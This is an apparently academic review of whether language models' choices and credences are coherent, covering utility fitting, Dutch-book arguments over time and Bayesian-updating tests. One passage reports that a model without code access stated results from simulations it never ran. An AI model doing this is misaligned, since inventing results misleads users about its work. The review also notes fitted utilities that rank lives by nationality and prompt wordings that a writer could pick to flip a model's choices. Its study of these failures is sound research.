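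Another repair keeps the two options and treats choice as random. Each option has a fixed utility, the agent adds a random disturbance to it on each occasion, and it picks the option with the higher total. Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling a token has exactly this form. If u(i) is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then sampling with probabilities proportional to exp(u(i)/T) is the same as choosing the token with the highest value of

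u(i) + T·ε(i),

where each ε(i) is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

It doesn't follow that the model has a fixed utility for express shipping, because the scores depend on the whole prompt. Suppose it chooses express 30% of the time under the on-time wording and 80% under the late wording. With a fixed utility and the same amount of noise, the two rates would be equal. We could pool the choices, giving a 55% rate for express if both wordings are equally common, and treat the effect of wording as more noise. But the pooled rate wouldn't predict what the model will do in a particular conversation, and it would obscure the danger that a courier who writes the prompt could deliberately pick whichever wording suits him.

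In the fixed-utility model, the odds of choosing A over B are exp((u(A) − u(B))/T), which does not depend on any other option. Adding a third investment that is plainly worse should therefore leave the odds unchanged. In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, adding one could shift the odds, and so could moving an option to a different place in the menu. The strength of the tested model's preferences changed while their order stayed fairly stable, so its choices changed only when it was close to indifferent.

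### Tests for a finite set of choices

No experiment could check a ranking of infinitely many acts, so Andrews recommends theorems about finite sets of answers. Each theorem shows that a set passes a test if and only if some probabilities, some utilities or both could account for the answers. A set that passes would also pass any other test of the same standard, and the test can be applied without knowing the correct answers. For stated probabilities, Andrews uses de Finetti's theorem and measures failure by the size of the best available Dutch book.

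For choices between goods he uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on each of two days. On Monday apples cost $2 and pears $1, and it buys 4 apples and 2 pears. On Tuesday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On each day the other day's basket would have cost $8, so the model has chosen each basket over the other when the other was $2 cheaper. No utility function on which more fruit is better can fit both purchases. Afriat proved that a suitable function exists exactly when the choices contain no loop of this kind, of any length.

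A common way to measure failure is to shrink the budgets in these comparisons until the loop disappears. Here that happens at 80% of the original budget, so the score is 0.8. In a 2023 experiment that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 averaged over 0.997, where 1 is perfect. But it chose between only two goods and faced a fairly small number of budgets, which makes loops less likely.

A theorem that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015 tests beliefs and preferences together, as Savage's does. The model spends a budget on claims that each pay $1 in one state, such as rain or no rain. Suppose it maximizes expected utility, and each extra dollar is worth no more to it than the last. If it buys some of each claim, its purchases satisfy

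μ(s)u′(x(s)) = λp(s),

where μ(s) is its probability for state s, x(s) the amount it will receive there, u′ the value of one more dollar, p(s) the price of the claim, and λ a number that depends on the day's budget and prices. Dividing the equation for rain by the one for no rain removes λ. Comparing two days then removes the probabilities, and only prices and purchases are left.

For example, suppose the model buys more rain claims and fewer dry claims on Monday than on Tuesday. If rain claims were more expensive relative to dry claims on Monday, no single probability of rain and single utility function of this sort can explain its choices. The full condition extends the comparison to longer chains. Andrews knows of no study that has applied such a test to language models.

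He also counts it as a violation when two descriptions of the same problem lead to choices that don't fit together. But he would give the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers in different roles should agree. This distinction is sensible, since changing the role may change the agent, while paraphrasing a question does not. Passing the test would still show only that the model's answers in that role fit some beliefs and some goals, and Andrews warns that both could be terrible.

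### Utility functions fitted to model choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. In most of the experiments they put each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and they combined answers from both orders of the options. They assumed that the utility of each event varies around a mean μ with variance σ², following a normal distribution, so that a model chooses x over y with probability

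Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 0.5 when the two means are the same and approaches 1 as x's mean rises further above the other. They found the best-fitting means and variances, then checked how well these predicted held-out choices.

Predictions improved with model size. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of events, compared with 25% if each choice were made by coin toss. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow, and some of the values alarmed them. For example, the utilities they fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for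 one Japanese life.

Such utilities may poorly predict what a model does outside the questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks.

The results also depend on how one treats the order of the options. Some models kept answering "A" whichever event was in that position. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it, and averaged the two orders, which turned such answers into a 50–50 split. They supported this interpretation with the finding that the averaged data gave much better predictions. It is a fair account of near-ties, but averaging can also create consistency that none of the separate sets of choices had. In the moral comparisons by Wasson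 and colleagues, none of Gemini's 12 sets was consistent with a mixture of rankings, yet their average was. The averages for four of the five models also agreed closely with one another, all placing physical harm first and disloyalty last. But only 8 of the 60 separate sets showed a ranking that the model followed at least 90% of the time on every pair, so someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the models shared a firm moral hierarchy.

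In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raise a version of the triviality objection. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is easy, and that what matters is whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should not prefer B to an improved version of A. They took 100 of the events from *Utility Engineering* and had a model write versions of each, forming a seven-step scale from least to most desirable. They then compared every version with 30 other events, 20 times each.

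When choosing between two versions of the same event, the models picked the better one 97% of the time on average. When the versions were compared with the other events, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences rose or stayed level throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on did best, at 80.1%. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4. The largest still scored 58.6%, compared with 74.3% for the middle one, which counts against the claim that coherence increases with scale. Andrews reports that reasoning also made models in *Sparks of Rationality* follow the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more closely.

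The measure is strict, because a drop of one answer in 20 is enough to make a sequence fail, and an agent with fixed utilities and random noise would sometimes fail it. The win rates also followed a steady trend closely, with an average R² of 0.93, so the models were responding to the improvements. But random noise does not explain all the failures. Ajayi and colleagues ran the comparisons at a temperature of 0 and found that models usually chose decisively, even where their choices were inconsistent. Failures were also concentrated in certain subjects. With reasoning on, 89% of sequences about life and species passed, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom.

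Those sequences changed what happens in each event, rather than how the prompt describes it. Mazeika and colleagues did test rewording on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, by translating the questions into other languages, introducing typing errors, rephrasing the request, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long software logs. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, but with hundreds of events, many pairs could still reverse order. If the utilities from two wordings were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95, about one pair of events in ten would be ranked in the opposite order, and a dealer who writes the prompts could look for those pairs.

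## Bets placed at different times and who bears the loss

A bookmaker can make some of his bets today and the rest tomorrow, after the agent has learned something. If the bets together guarantee the agent a loss, they form a diachronic Dutch book. Philosophers have used such books to argue that an agent's later credences must fit its earlier ones. But a bookmaker can also make a certain profit from two people who disagree, so anyone making this argument has to explain why one person at two times is a different case. The same question arises for a language model's forward passes, turns in a conversation, sessions and copies.

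### A bookmaker who returns after the news

A conditional credence is a credence in one proposition on the supposition that another is true. Suppose a woman thinks it 50% likely that clouds will gather by evening, and 37.5% likely that they will gather and rain will follow. Her credence in rain given clouds is then 0.375/0.5, or 75%. If she learns only that clouds have gathered, conditionalization requires her credence in rain to become 75%.

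David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument for this rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Suppose the woman breaks the rule because her credence in rain will be only 65% if she sees clouds. In the morning, a bookmaker sells her a bet that pays $40 if it rains. He charges $30, which is 75% of $40, and promises a refund if no clouds appear. She also bets him $2 at even odds that clouds will gather. If they do, he returns in the evening and offers to buy back the rain bet for $26, which is 65% of $40. Every price is fair by her credences at the time.

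| | Clouds, then rain | Clouds, no rain | No clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain bet, bought in the morning for $30 | +$10 | −$30 | $0 (refund) |
| $2 bet on clouds | +$2 | +$2 | −$2 |
| Rain bet, sold back in the evening for $26 | −$14 | +$26 | no sale |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

If clouds gather, she loses $4 by buying at $30 and selling at $26. The bet on clouds pays her $2 if they gather and costs her $2 if they don't, so she loses $2 either way. *Diachronic Dutch Books* gives the general formula. If d is her credence in the news, n her credence in the hypothesis given the news, and r the credence she will have after the news, she loses d(n − r) for every dollar at stake. Here she loses 0.5 × 0.10 × $40 = $2. If r were higher than n, the bookmaker would take the other side of each bet. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* uses the same credences with stakes of $100, and the bookmaker adds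 a cent to each deal to make it better than fair.

The bookmaker must know in the morning what the woman will think if she sees clouds, or he can't tell how large to make the bet on clouds. One can therefore apply the rule to her plans instead of her actual changes of mind. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) gives a version in which the credence she plans to adopt after each possible piece of evidence must equal her present credence given that evidence. The woman breaks this rule in the morning, because she thinks rain 75% likely given clouds but plans to think it 65% likely if she sees them. Someone who had the right plan and then unexpectedly changed her mind would not break it.

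### Deferring to one's later opinions

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen extended the argument by replacing the clouds with a fact about the agent. Let the news be that the woman's own credence in rain will be 65% this evening. If she now thinks rain 75% likely on the supposition that this will happen, the same bets cost her the same $2. To be safe from them she must obey a principle that van Fraassen called Reflection,

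P₀(H | P₁(H) = r) = r,

where P₀ is her credence function now and P₁ is the one she will have later. In other words, she must defer to her own future opinions.

Sometimes you should adopt now the credence you expect to have later. Hedden imagines an envelope with your blood test results on your desk. If you know that you will be optimistic about your health once you have read them, you should be optimistic already. But he also imagines someone who plans to go out drinking and expects that, once drunk, she will overestimate how safely she can drive. She should not adopt that estimate while sober. *Diachronic Dutch Books* gives a version of William Talbott's example, in which a woman eating spaghetti suspects that she will later forget what she ate. She would then give spaghetti a probability of 10%, because she has it for dinner one night in ten, but that is no reason to doubt now that she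 is eating it.

Since the argument for Reflection uses the same bets as the argument for conditionalization, these examples cast doubt on both. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) raises this worry and answers that, once "sure loss" is defined precisely, people who violate Reflection do not face one. Some critics gave examples like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disorder his mind. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to them with a new argument that did not rely on Dutch books.

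### The couple with a joint account

David Christensen objected in 1991 that the same reasoning would imply that a married couple is irrational. Suppose one spouse has a credence of 25% in rain and the other has a credence of 50%. A bookmaker pays the first spouse $1 for a bet that pays $4 if it rains, and sells an identical bet to the second for $2. If it rains, the couple pay out $4 and collect $4, and if it stays dry, neither bet pays. Either way, their joint account is $1 poorer. But neither spouse need be irrational, since they may have heard different forecasts.

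Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, notes that any diachronic Dutch book becomes a book against two people if we replace the agent's later self with someone else. Conversely, a book against two people can become a diachronic book against one. Suppose a woman thinks rain 25% likely at noon, then hears a forecast and thinks it 50% likely at six. A bookmaker who foresaw this at noon could buy a bet from her for $1 that pays $4 if it rains, then sell it back to her for $2. Christensen imagined a bookmaker who foresees every such change of mind. This bookmaker could profit from anyone who learns anything, but that is no reason to stop learning.

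Defenders of the diachronic argument can exclude this bookmaker because he knows more than the agent does. That reply is fair, since Lewis's strategy works even if the woman knows everything the bookmaker knows. But it doesn't answer the case of the couple, because each spouse may know the other's opinion and the price of both bets. They can then see that the two bets together will lose them $1, which gives them a good reason not to bet but no evidence about the weather.

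Christensen argues that a sure loss reveals an inconsistency in a set of beliefs but cannot show whether that set ought to be consistent. Few people doubt that one person's beliefs at one moment ought to be consistent. We need a further argument to require the same of a couple, or of one person at two times, and the joint account does not provide it. If the spouses opened separate accounts, they would share no loss, but their opinions would be just as inconsistent. And one person could not excuse contradictory beliefs by keeping two bank accounts.

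Miller, by contrast, thinks that an ideally rational agent would be safe from all these books, because he treats spouses, earlier and later selves, and parallel processors alike as peers that have to agree. Computer scientists call a fault "Byzantine" if it shows different symptoms to different observers, as when a broken processor reports one value to one neighbour and another to the next. If you add up a restaurant bill twice and get two totals, you are in the same position as two diners who each add it up once and disagree.

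The comparison works for a restaurant bill, which has one correct total that both diners could calculate. It works less well for the weather, because people may disagree about rain without reasoning badly. Miller avoids this problem by giving all ideal agents the same starting probabilities, but two such agents who had heard different forecasts would still quote different prices. It is easier to accept his practical advice that it is irrational to visit a bookmaker with your partner if you have a joint account and think your beliefs conflict.

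### Earlier and later selves as separate deciders

Hedden goes further than Christensen and rejects all requirements on how your attitudes at one time should fit your attitudes at another. On his view, which he calls time-slice rationality, what you ought to believe now does not depend directly on what you believed before, and your beliefs about your own past and future opinions count just as your beliefs about other people's opinions do.

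Hedden compares a physicist, Fickle Frank, with the physicists at a conference in Frankfurt. Frank changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. The physicists at the conference hold as many different views as he does, but nobody thinks they are irrational. Hedden thinks this is because they have read different papers and run different experiments, not because a person must agree with himself but need not agree with others. In his view, if the physicists all had the same evidence, they too ought to agree.

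One of his arguments uses a teleporter that destroys a woman in New York and creates an exact duplicate of her in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman. But to decide what the duplicate in Los Angeles should believe, we only need to know her present evidence. Conditionalization ties her credences to those of the woman in New York only if they are the same person, so it makes what she should believe depend on a question of identity that seems irrelevant.

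Hedden sees a diachronic Dutch book as a prisoner's dilemma between earlier and later selves. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Suppose clouds have gathered in the rain example. The woman's morning self considers the evening sale a $4 mistake, because she values the bet at $30 and it sold for $26. Her evening self thinks the morning bets were worth −$2, because she overpaid by $4 for the rain bet and won $2 on the clouds. If the bookmaker adds a cent to each deal, each self prefers to accept her own deals whatever the other does, although both would rather neither had dealt with him. Hedden concludes that neither self is irrational.

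Prisoners may not care about each other, whereas most people care about their future selves. Hedden replies that the two selves lose money because, like the married couple, they have different opinions about how best to serve an interest they share, not because they are indifferent to each other.

In a Substack post defending the time-slice view, DiGiovanni adds that an earlier self can sometimes protect both herself and her later self by binding the later self to a course of action, or by refusing an offer because she foresees a bad choice later. Merely intending a course of action does not bind the later self. In the rain example, however, refusing the morning bets helps only if it keeps the bookmaker from returning. If he will offer to buy a rain bet for $26 in the evening anyway, her morning self expects that sale to cost her $4 if clouds gather. The chance of clouds is 50%, so she expects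 to lose $2 on average whether or not she accepts the morning bets.

Even so, paying to go back and forth looks foolish. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain why without assuming any norm of rationality over time. A game-show contestant puts a $50 voucher in the box containing a beach holiday, then changes her mind and takes the box with the skiing holiday, so she forfeits the voucher. We judge her more harshly than a contestant who loses the voucher because a die decided which holiday went in which box. Doody's explanation is that people want to be able to tell flattering and plausible stories about themselves, and she could have done so by taking the beach holiday, which would have hidden her change of mind. He warns against fully trusting our intuitions about creatures without a social life. If he is right, our impression that a language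 model is irrational when it contradicts an earlier session may come partly from habits we learned by judging people.

### The case for norms over time

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, grants that what you should believe at any moment depends only on your state of mind at that moment. He argues that this still leaves room for norms that apply over time. A flying arrow occupies a single place at each instant, but it doesn't follow that the arrow never moves. Similarly, a person can disobey the order "Don't move!" only over an interval, not at a single instant. Podgorski thinks rationality includes norms of this kind, which apply to processes such as reasoning.

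In one of Podgorski's examples, a woman learns something and reasons her way to a new belief. A second woman begins the same reasoning, but halfway through, lightning strikes her and she forgets the evidence. Elsewhere, lightning strikes a third woman and happens to put her brain in the state that would have come next, and she completes the reasoning. Together, the second and third women go through the same series of mental states as the first, but only the first woman formed a belief in response to her evidence. According to Podgorski, her states are united because earlier ones caused later ones in the right way, and we can see this without settling any puzzle about personal identity.

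This is a good answer to Hedden, but it gives little support to the diachronic Dutch book. Podgorski points out that a convenient series of lightning strikes could make someone's credences obey conditionalization. A bookmaker deals only with the credences, so his profits are the same whether those credences result from good reasoning or luck.

In 2009, Briggs defended the argument for conditionalization but rejected the one for Reflection, holding that some Dutch books show only that an agent doubts herself. Under Briggs's "suppositional test", an agent is incoherent if the bets she actually accepts would lose in every possible situation consistent with her evidence. In the conditionalization version of the rain example, if the woman sees no clouds, she has made only the morning bets, and they lose $2 in every situation her evidence allows. In the Reflection version, she has again made only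 the morning bets if her evening credence is not 65%. But she may not know her own credence, so her evidence may allow that it is 65%, and in that case these bets would gain her $12 if it rained. By this test, she is therefore self-doubting rather than incoherent.

*Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that the verdict changes if the spaghetti eater will know her own credence. Suppose someone later offers her a bet about her dinner, and her response reveals her credence. Her evidence then rules out the situations that had kept the test from counting her as incoherent, so the test now does. Yet it is hard to see how learning her own opinion could make her incoherent. In correspondence, Briggs accepted this result and replied that a coherent agent must be certain that she will conditionalize. This is a demanding requirement, since someone who correctly works out which chess player can force checkmate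 may still be unsure that she made no mistake. *Diachronic Dutch Books* concludes that the arguments for conditionalization and Reflection either both succeed or both fail.

Zollman and Dorst examine what happens when an agent is unsure of her own credences. Suppose she has a credence of 50% in heads before a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, she will become certain of it, but if it lands tails, she will stay at 50%. She therefore expects her later credence in heads to be 75% on average, although it is 50% now, which violates Reflection. A bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on heads from her for 50 cents today. If her price tomorrow is $1, the coin has landed heads and he collects his dollar. If it is still 50 cents, he knows the coin has landed tails and sells her two worthless bets on heads for $1. In either case he makes 50 cents.

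She could draw the same conclusion from her own price. If she learns her credence only by quoting it, she can correct it before he trades, but then she stops violating Reflection as soon as she acts. If the bookmaker must instead fix all his offers in advance, he can't respond to her prices and has no sure way to profit from her. Even then, he can exploit an agent who always knows her own credences but will take seriously tomorrow a possibility she rules out today. Zollman and Dorst also show that the woman who is unsure of her credences never expects to do better by deciding now than by leaving the decision to her later self, so in this sense her violation of Reflection is harmless.

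All this assumes that she reliably acts on her credences. If her responses are noisy, no set of bets guarantees her a loss, because she might refuse any of them. Even someone with a credence of 75% in heads and 75% in tails will then lose money only on average. Zollman and Dorst suggest judging an agent's underlying dispositions instead, although they leave open what a bookmaker should be allowed to learn from the agent's actions.

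### Passes, turns, sessions and copies

None of these works discusses language models, so applying their arguments to one requires inference. With a language model, one party may hold the beliefs, another may lose the money, and a third may be the one who ought to prevent the inconsistency.

Two forward passes within one answer are the easiest case. Suppose a reply puts the chance of rain given clouds at 75% in its first paragraph and 65% in its last, with no explanation. Different forward passes produced the two figures, but a user who receives the whole reply gets them together, so the ordinary synchronic argument applies. The passes also form the kind of process Podgorski has in mind, since the later ones compute from text that the earlier ones produced. It is natural to attribute both figures to the model in that conversation and to expect the model to make them agree. Whoever acts on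 the reply bears the loss. The model may still revise a figure as it reasons. If it writes 75%, finds a mistake and settles on 65%, only the final figure should count. A bookmaker could exploit the change only if the software let the model trade before it finished its answer.

The rain strategy can work as Lewis intended across two turns of one conversation. Suppose a user lets a model bet with her money. In the morning, the model puts the chance of rain at 75%, given that clouds gather, and makes the two morning bets. In the evening, she tells it that clouds have gathered, and it puts the chance of rain at 65%. The credences belong to the model in that conversation, and the user loses the $2.

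The transcript alone doesn't give the model a reason to refuse the evening sale. At 65%, the morning bets have an expected value of −$2, and the sale only makes that loss certain. But the transcript also shows that the model gave 75% for this same situation. If it has learned nothing except that clouds gathered, both figures rest on the same information, so it should either return to 75% or explain what was wrong with the earlier figure. The operator could instead have the software block the evening sale. That would remove the sure loss but leave the user with a gamble that gains $12 if it rains and loses $28 if it doesn't.

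A bookmaker with a copy of the weights could run the evening turn in the morning, with the news about clouds already included, and learn that the model will probably answer 65%. If the model predicts that it will answer 75%, his position is much like that of Christensen's foreseeing bookmaker, and his profit is weaker evidence of incoherence.

Two sessions with no shared notes look more like the married couple. Suppose one session gives rain a 25% chance and the other gives it 50%, and a bookmaker makes the same two bets with them as with the couple. If the sessions work for two strangers, each stranger risks her own money, and nobody is certain to lose. If they bet from one user's account, that user is certain to lose $1. To find out who is at fault, we also need to know why the sessions' answers differ.

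If only one session had seen the weather forecast, both answers may be reasonable. The model is then not required to give matching answers, but the deployed system may be, because its software could pass the forecast or a list of open bets from one session to the other. A company that sells the system as a manager for a single account should make sure the software passes this information on. If both sessions had the same information, the difference is not justified even on the time-slice view, since Hedden thinks the same evidence requires the same credence whoever has it. The fault is then in how the model answers or in the random draw, and it would exist even if no money were at stake.

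When one company runs many copies, the loss can grow quickly. Suppose 5,000 copies price the $4 rain bet at $1 and another 5,000 price it at $2, all trading with the company's money. A bookmaker who buys one bet from each copy in the first group and sells one to each copy in the second makes a certain $5,000. The copies may have good reasons to disagree, as the physicists in Frankfurt do, because each has read different messages. But the company pays for their combined bets and can see all their prices, so it should stop them from trading against one another. It could set prices centrally or check its total position before accepting a bet, without changing any copy's opinion.

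The company might also have the copies vote on each price. In a 1982 paper, part of the research on faulty processors that Miller draws on, Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that a group needs at least 3t + 1 members to guarantee agreement if t of them may send conflicting messages, so four can tolerate one unreliable member. Fewer are enough if nobody can forge a message. But copies with the same weights may all make the same mistake, which a vote can't correct. If every copy gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain, the vote will return the same incoherent pair.

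## Rebuilding the same beliefs from fixed weights and a growing text

An agent can be coherent over time without storing any beliefs. It can recompute each credence when asked, as long as it always starts from the same assumptions and still has all its evidence. A language model might be able to do this within a conversation, because its weights are fixed and the text it reads usually grows.

### A fixed prior and the total evidence

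Hedden proposes replacing ordinary conditionalization with a rule about a single moment, which he calls Synchronic Conditionalization. Let P be a prior, a probability function that rates how plausible every proposition is in the absence of evidence. If an agent's total evidence is E, her credence in any proposition H should be P(H | E).

The rule doesn't mention earlier credences, yet an agent who follows it also obeys ordinary conditionalization while her evidence only accumulates. Suppose her evidence is E₁ at first and she then learns E₂. Her credences at the two times are

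P₁(H) = P(H | E₁),

P₂(H) = P(H | E₁ and E₂) = P₁(H | E₂).

Her new credence equals her old credence conditional on what she has learned, even though she never consulted the old one. Lewis's bookmaker, who profits from people who violate conditionalization, therefore cannot exploit her.

Hedden adds that there is only one rational prior. If there were more, an agent like Fickle Frank could switch priors several times a day and still satisfy the rule, with a different P each time. Hedden concedes that nobody has found a finite list of formal principles that singles out this prior. Under hp-Conditionalization, a related principle by the philosopher Christopher Meacham, an agent conditions her "hypothetical priors" on her present evidence. The two-line proof requires only that the prior stay fixed, and a model's weights are fixed from one answer to the next, whether or not they encode a rational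 prior.

### A coin and its record

Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and the prior treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that the first k tosses all land heads is the average of xᵏ over all chances x, which is 1/(k + 1). After k heads in a row, the probability of another is therefore 1/(k + 2) divided by 1/(k + 1), or (k + 1)/(k + 2). That gives 1/2 before any toss, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. More generally, after k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

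A bettor who sees only an agent's prices can't tell whether the agent remembers the figure 2/3 and revises it to 3/4, or remembers no figures and applies the formula to the written record each time.

Suppose that after two heads the software deletes both tosses from the second agent's record. The formula then gives 1/2 again. A bettor who knew this would happen could sell her a $1 bet on heads for 75 cents, wait for the deletion, and buy it back for 50 cents. He makes 25 cents before anyone tosses the coin again.

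| First two tosses | Price of heads before the cut | Price after the cut | Bettor's gain on a $1 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | $0.75 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| One of each | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Two tails | $0.25 | $0.50 | $0.25 |

He can even lock in a profit before the first toss. The prior gives each row of the table a probability of 1/3, so the agent will sell him a bet for 8⅓ cents that pays 25 cents if the two tosses differ. He then makes 16⅔ cents whatever happens.

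The bettor knows about the cut and the agent may not. He is therefore like the foreseeing bookmaker, and the agent's loss need not show that she reasoned badly. Hedden would say she didn't. In one of his examples, a coin toss decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, her memory of the sea is replaced on arrival with a false memory of the mountains. If she goes by the mountains, she can't tell on arrival that her memory is genuine, so Hedden thinks her credence that she came that way should drop from certainty to 50%. Ordinary conditionalization would keep her certain, because she has learned nothing new.

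Critics object that someone can throw evidence away without violating such a rule. With a language model, we can trace the fault to the software, which caused the loss by emptying the record while a bet was open. The model is right to answer 1/2 from an empty record.

Schwarz (2025) also challenges the view that belief should match present evidence alone. He points out that inconclusive evidence can support something only if the prior is biased against scenarios in which evidence misleads. This seems to make lost warnings especially harmful. If a conversation opens with a warning that a data feed is faulty and the software later drops that warning, a model that follows Hedden's rule will go back to trusting the feed.

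A note could repair some of the damage, depending on what it contains. The coin bettor could work out her earlier credence from a receipt for 75 cents, but not how much evidence it was based on, because two heads in two tosses and five heads in six both give 3/4. If the next toss lands tails, her credence would fall to 3/5 in the first case and 2/3 in the second.

### Where the parallel is loose

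A model's weights and context correspond only loosely to a prior and evidence. The weights determine probabilities of tokens, and the context includes instructions, questions and the model's own earlier answers as well as evidence. An instruction to play a pessimist, for example, can lower a forecast without giving the model any information about the event. Even if the weights did encode a sensible prior, a forward pass might fail to compute P(H | E).

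Theory gives the parallel only limited support. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses a result by Xie and colleagues about an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes with states an observer can't see directly. Under certain assumptions, this predictor learns from examples in its context as a Bayesian would. The result doesn't cover arbitrary English prompts, so experiments are needed to find out whether real models update this way.

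### The martingale test

After one head, our agent's credence in heads is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 3/4, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. Her expected next credence is

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3,

the same as her present one. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If she could predict that her credence would rise on average, she would already have reason to raise it. The agent with the deleted record fails this test, since anyone who knows of the cut can predict that her credence will fall from 3/4 to 1/2. Passing it is not enough to show good learning, however. An agent that answered 1/2 forever, whatever the coin did, would pass too.

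In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the test to models that extend a dataset. They imagine a drug trial with 100 patients in which a model is given the results for 50 and generates the other 50. Since the generated results are not observations, adding them should not, on average, change the prediction for a real patient. If it does, the model has created evidence out of nothing, which they call an "introspective hallucination".

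In their simplest experiment, Falck and colleagues gave models 50 outcomes from a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads and had them generate 25 or 100 more. They compared these continuations with those of a Bayesian learner that had a uniform prior. Over 25 outcomes, most models stayed within the learner's 95% range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 outcomes, the models left that range more often. Results were worse for numbers drawn from a bell curve, where every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated it when the data were short descriptions of patients.

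Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from context is not Bayesian. Their conclusion is fair for exact Bayesian learning, but they acknowledge that small errors build up over long sequences. A model with a 1% chance at each step of no longer treating the text as coin tosses would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. The results on short coin sequences suggest that some fairly old models were already close to Bayesian in an easy case.

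Later work adapts the test to other settings. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a version in which no time passes. For example, a model's probability that a patient has heart disease should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after each possible result of a further test, weighted by how likely it considers each result. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examines agents that run experiments, and adds a check on how much their beliefs change along the way. If p is a credence and p(1 − p) measures its uncertainty, the squared changes in a Bayesian's credence should, on average, add up to the reduction in her uncertainty. A credence that goes from 50% to 70% and back, twice, accumulates 0.16 in squared changes with no reduction in uncertainty.

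### Tests against Bayes' rule

One can also compare a model's new credence directly with the one Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models followed the rule more closely.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented a science called ProteinWorld. In each of five worlds, a model had to identify which of eight fictional classes a protein belonged to, using up to six experiments. The prompt stated the prior and the exact probabilities governing every result. At each step the model received all the results so far and gave its probabilities afresh, so it didn't have to carry any belief over from the previous step.

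Models that answered without reasoning gave the true class a final probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian who chose her own experiments. With reasoning, three recent open models came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent throughout. Most of their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation, but without a way to run code, it reported output from simulations it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues gave it a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation and performed about as well as the ideal agent.

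This is encouraging for the idea that a model can rebuild its beliefs, at least when the prompt contains the whole record and the model has room to calculate. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that although models could update in a roughly Bayesian way, their updates became smaller and less accurate as a game went on. Filbry and colleagues found that answers to linked questions were much more coherent within one dialogue than across separate chats.

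### How much evidence a belief is worth

Two models that give the same probability today may respond differently to tomorrow's evidence, just as two heads in two tosses and five in six lead to different answers after a tail. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave a model either a written sequence of coin tosses or just the counts, then added new tosses. They fitted the model's final answer to

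c + aπ + Sκ,

where π is the share of heads in the old evidence, κ is the share in the new, and c is a constant. If there are m new tosses, the old evidence is worth ma/S tosses. An ideal Bayesian who has seen 64 tosses gets 64 from this formula whether she read the sequence or the counts.

Without written reasoning, the models were often far off. They treated 64 tosses as worth between 20 and 53 when given the sequence, and between 9 and 151 when given the counts. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Suppose a model's credence in heads is 75% and the next 16 tosses are all tails. If the earlier evidence is worth 64 tosses, the credence falls to about 60%. It falls to 42% if the evidence is worth 20 tosses, and only to 68% if it is worth 151.

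Li and colleagues propose that these models re-estimate the weight of the evidence from whatever text they attend to, rather than keeping a running count. In one test, the researchers hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from later positions in Llama-3.1-8B. The model had processed the last 16 tosses while it could still attend to the earlier ones, yet its belief retained only 34% of its original dependence on the record and 29% of its weight.

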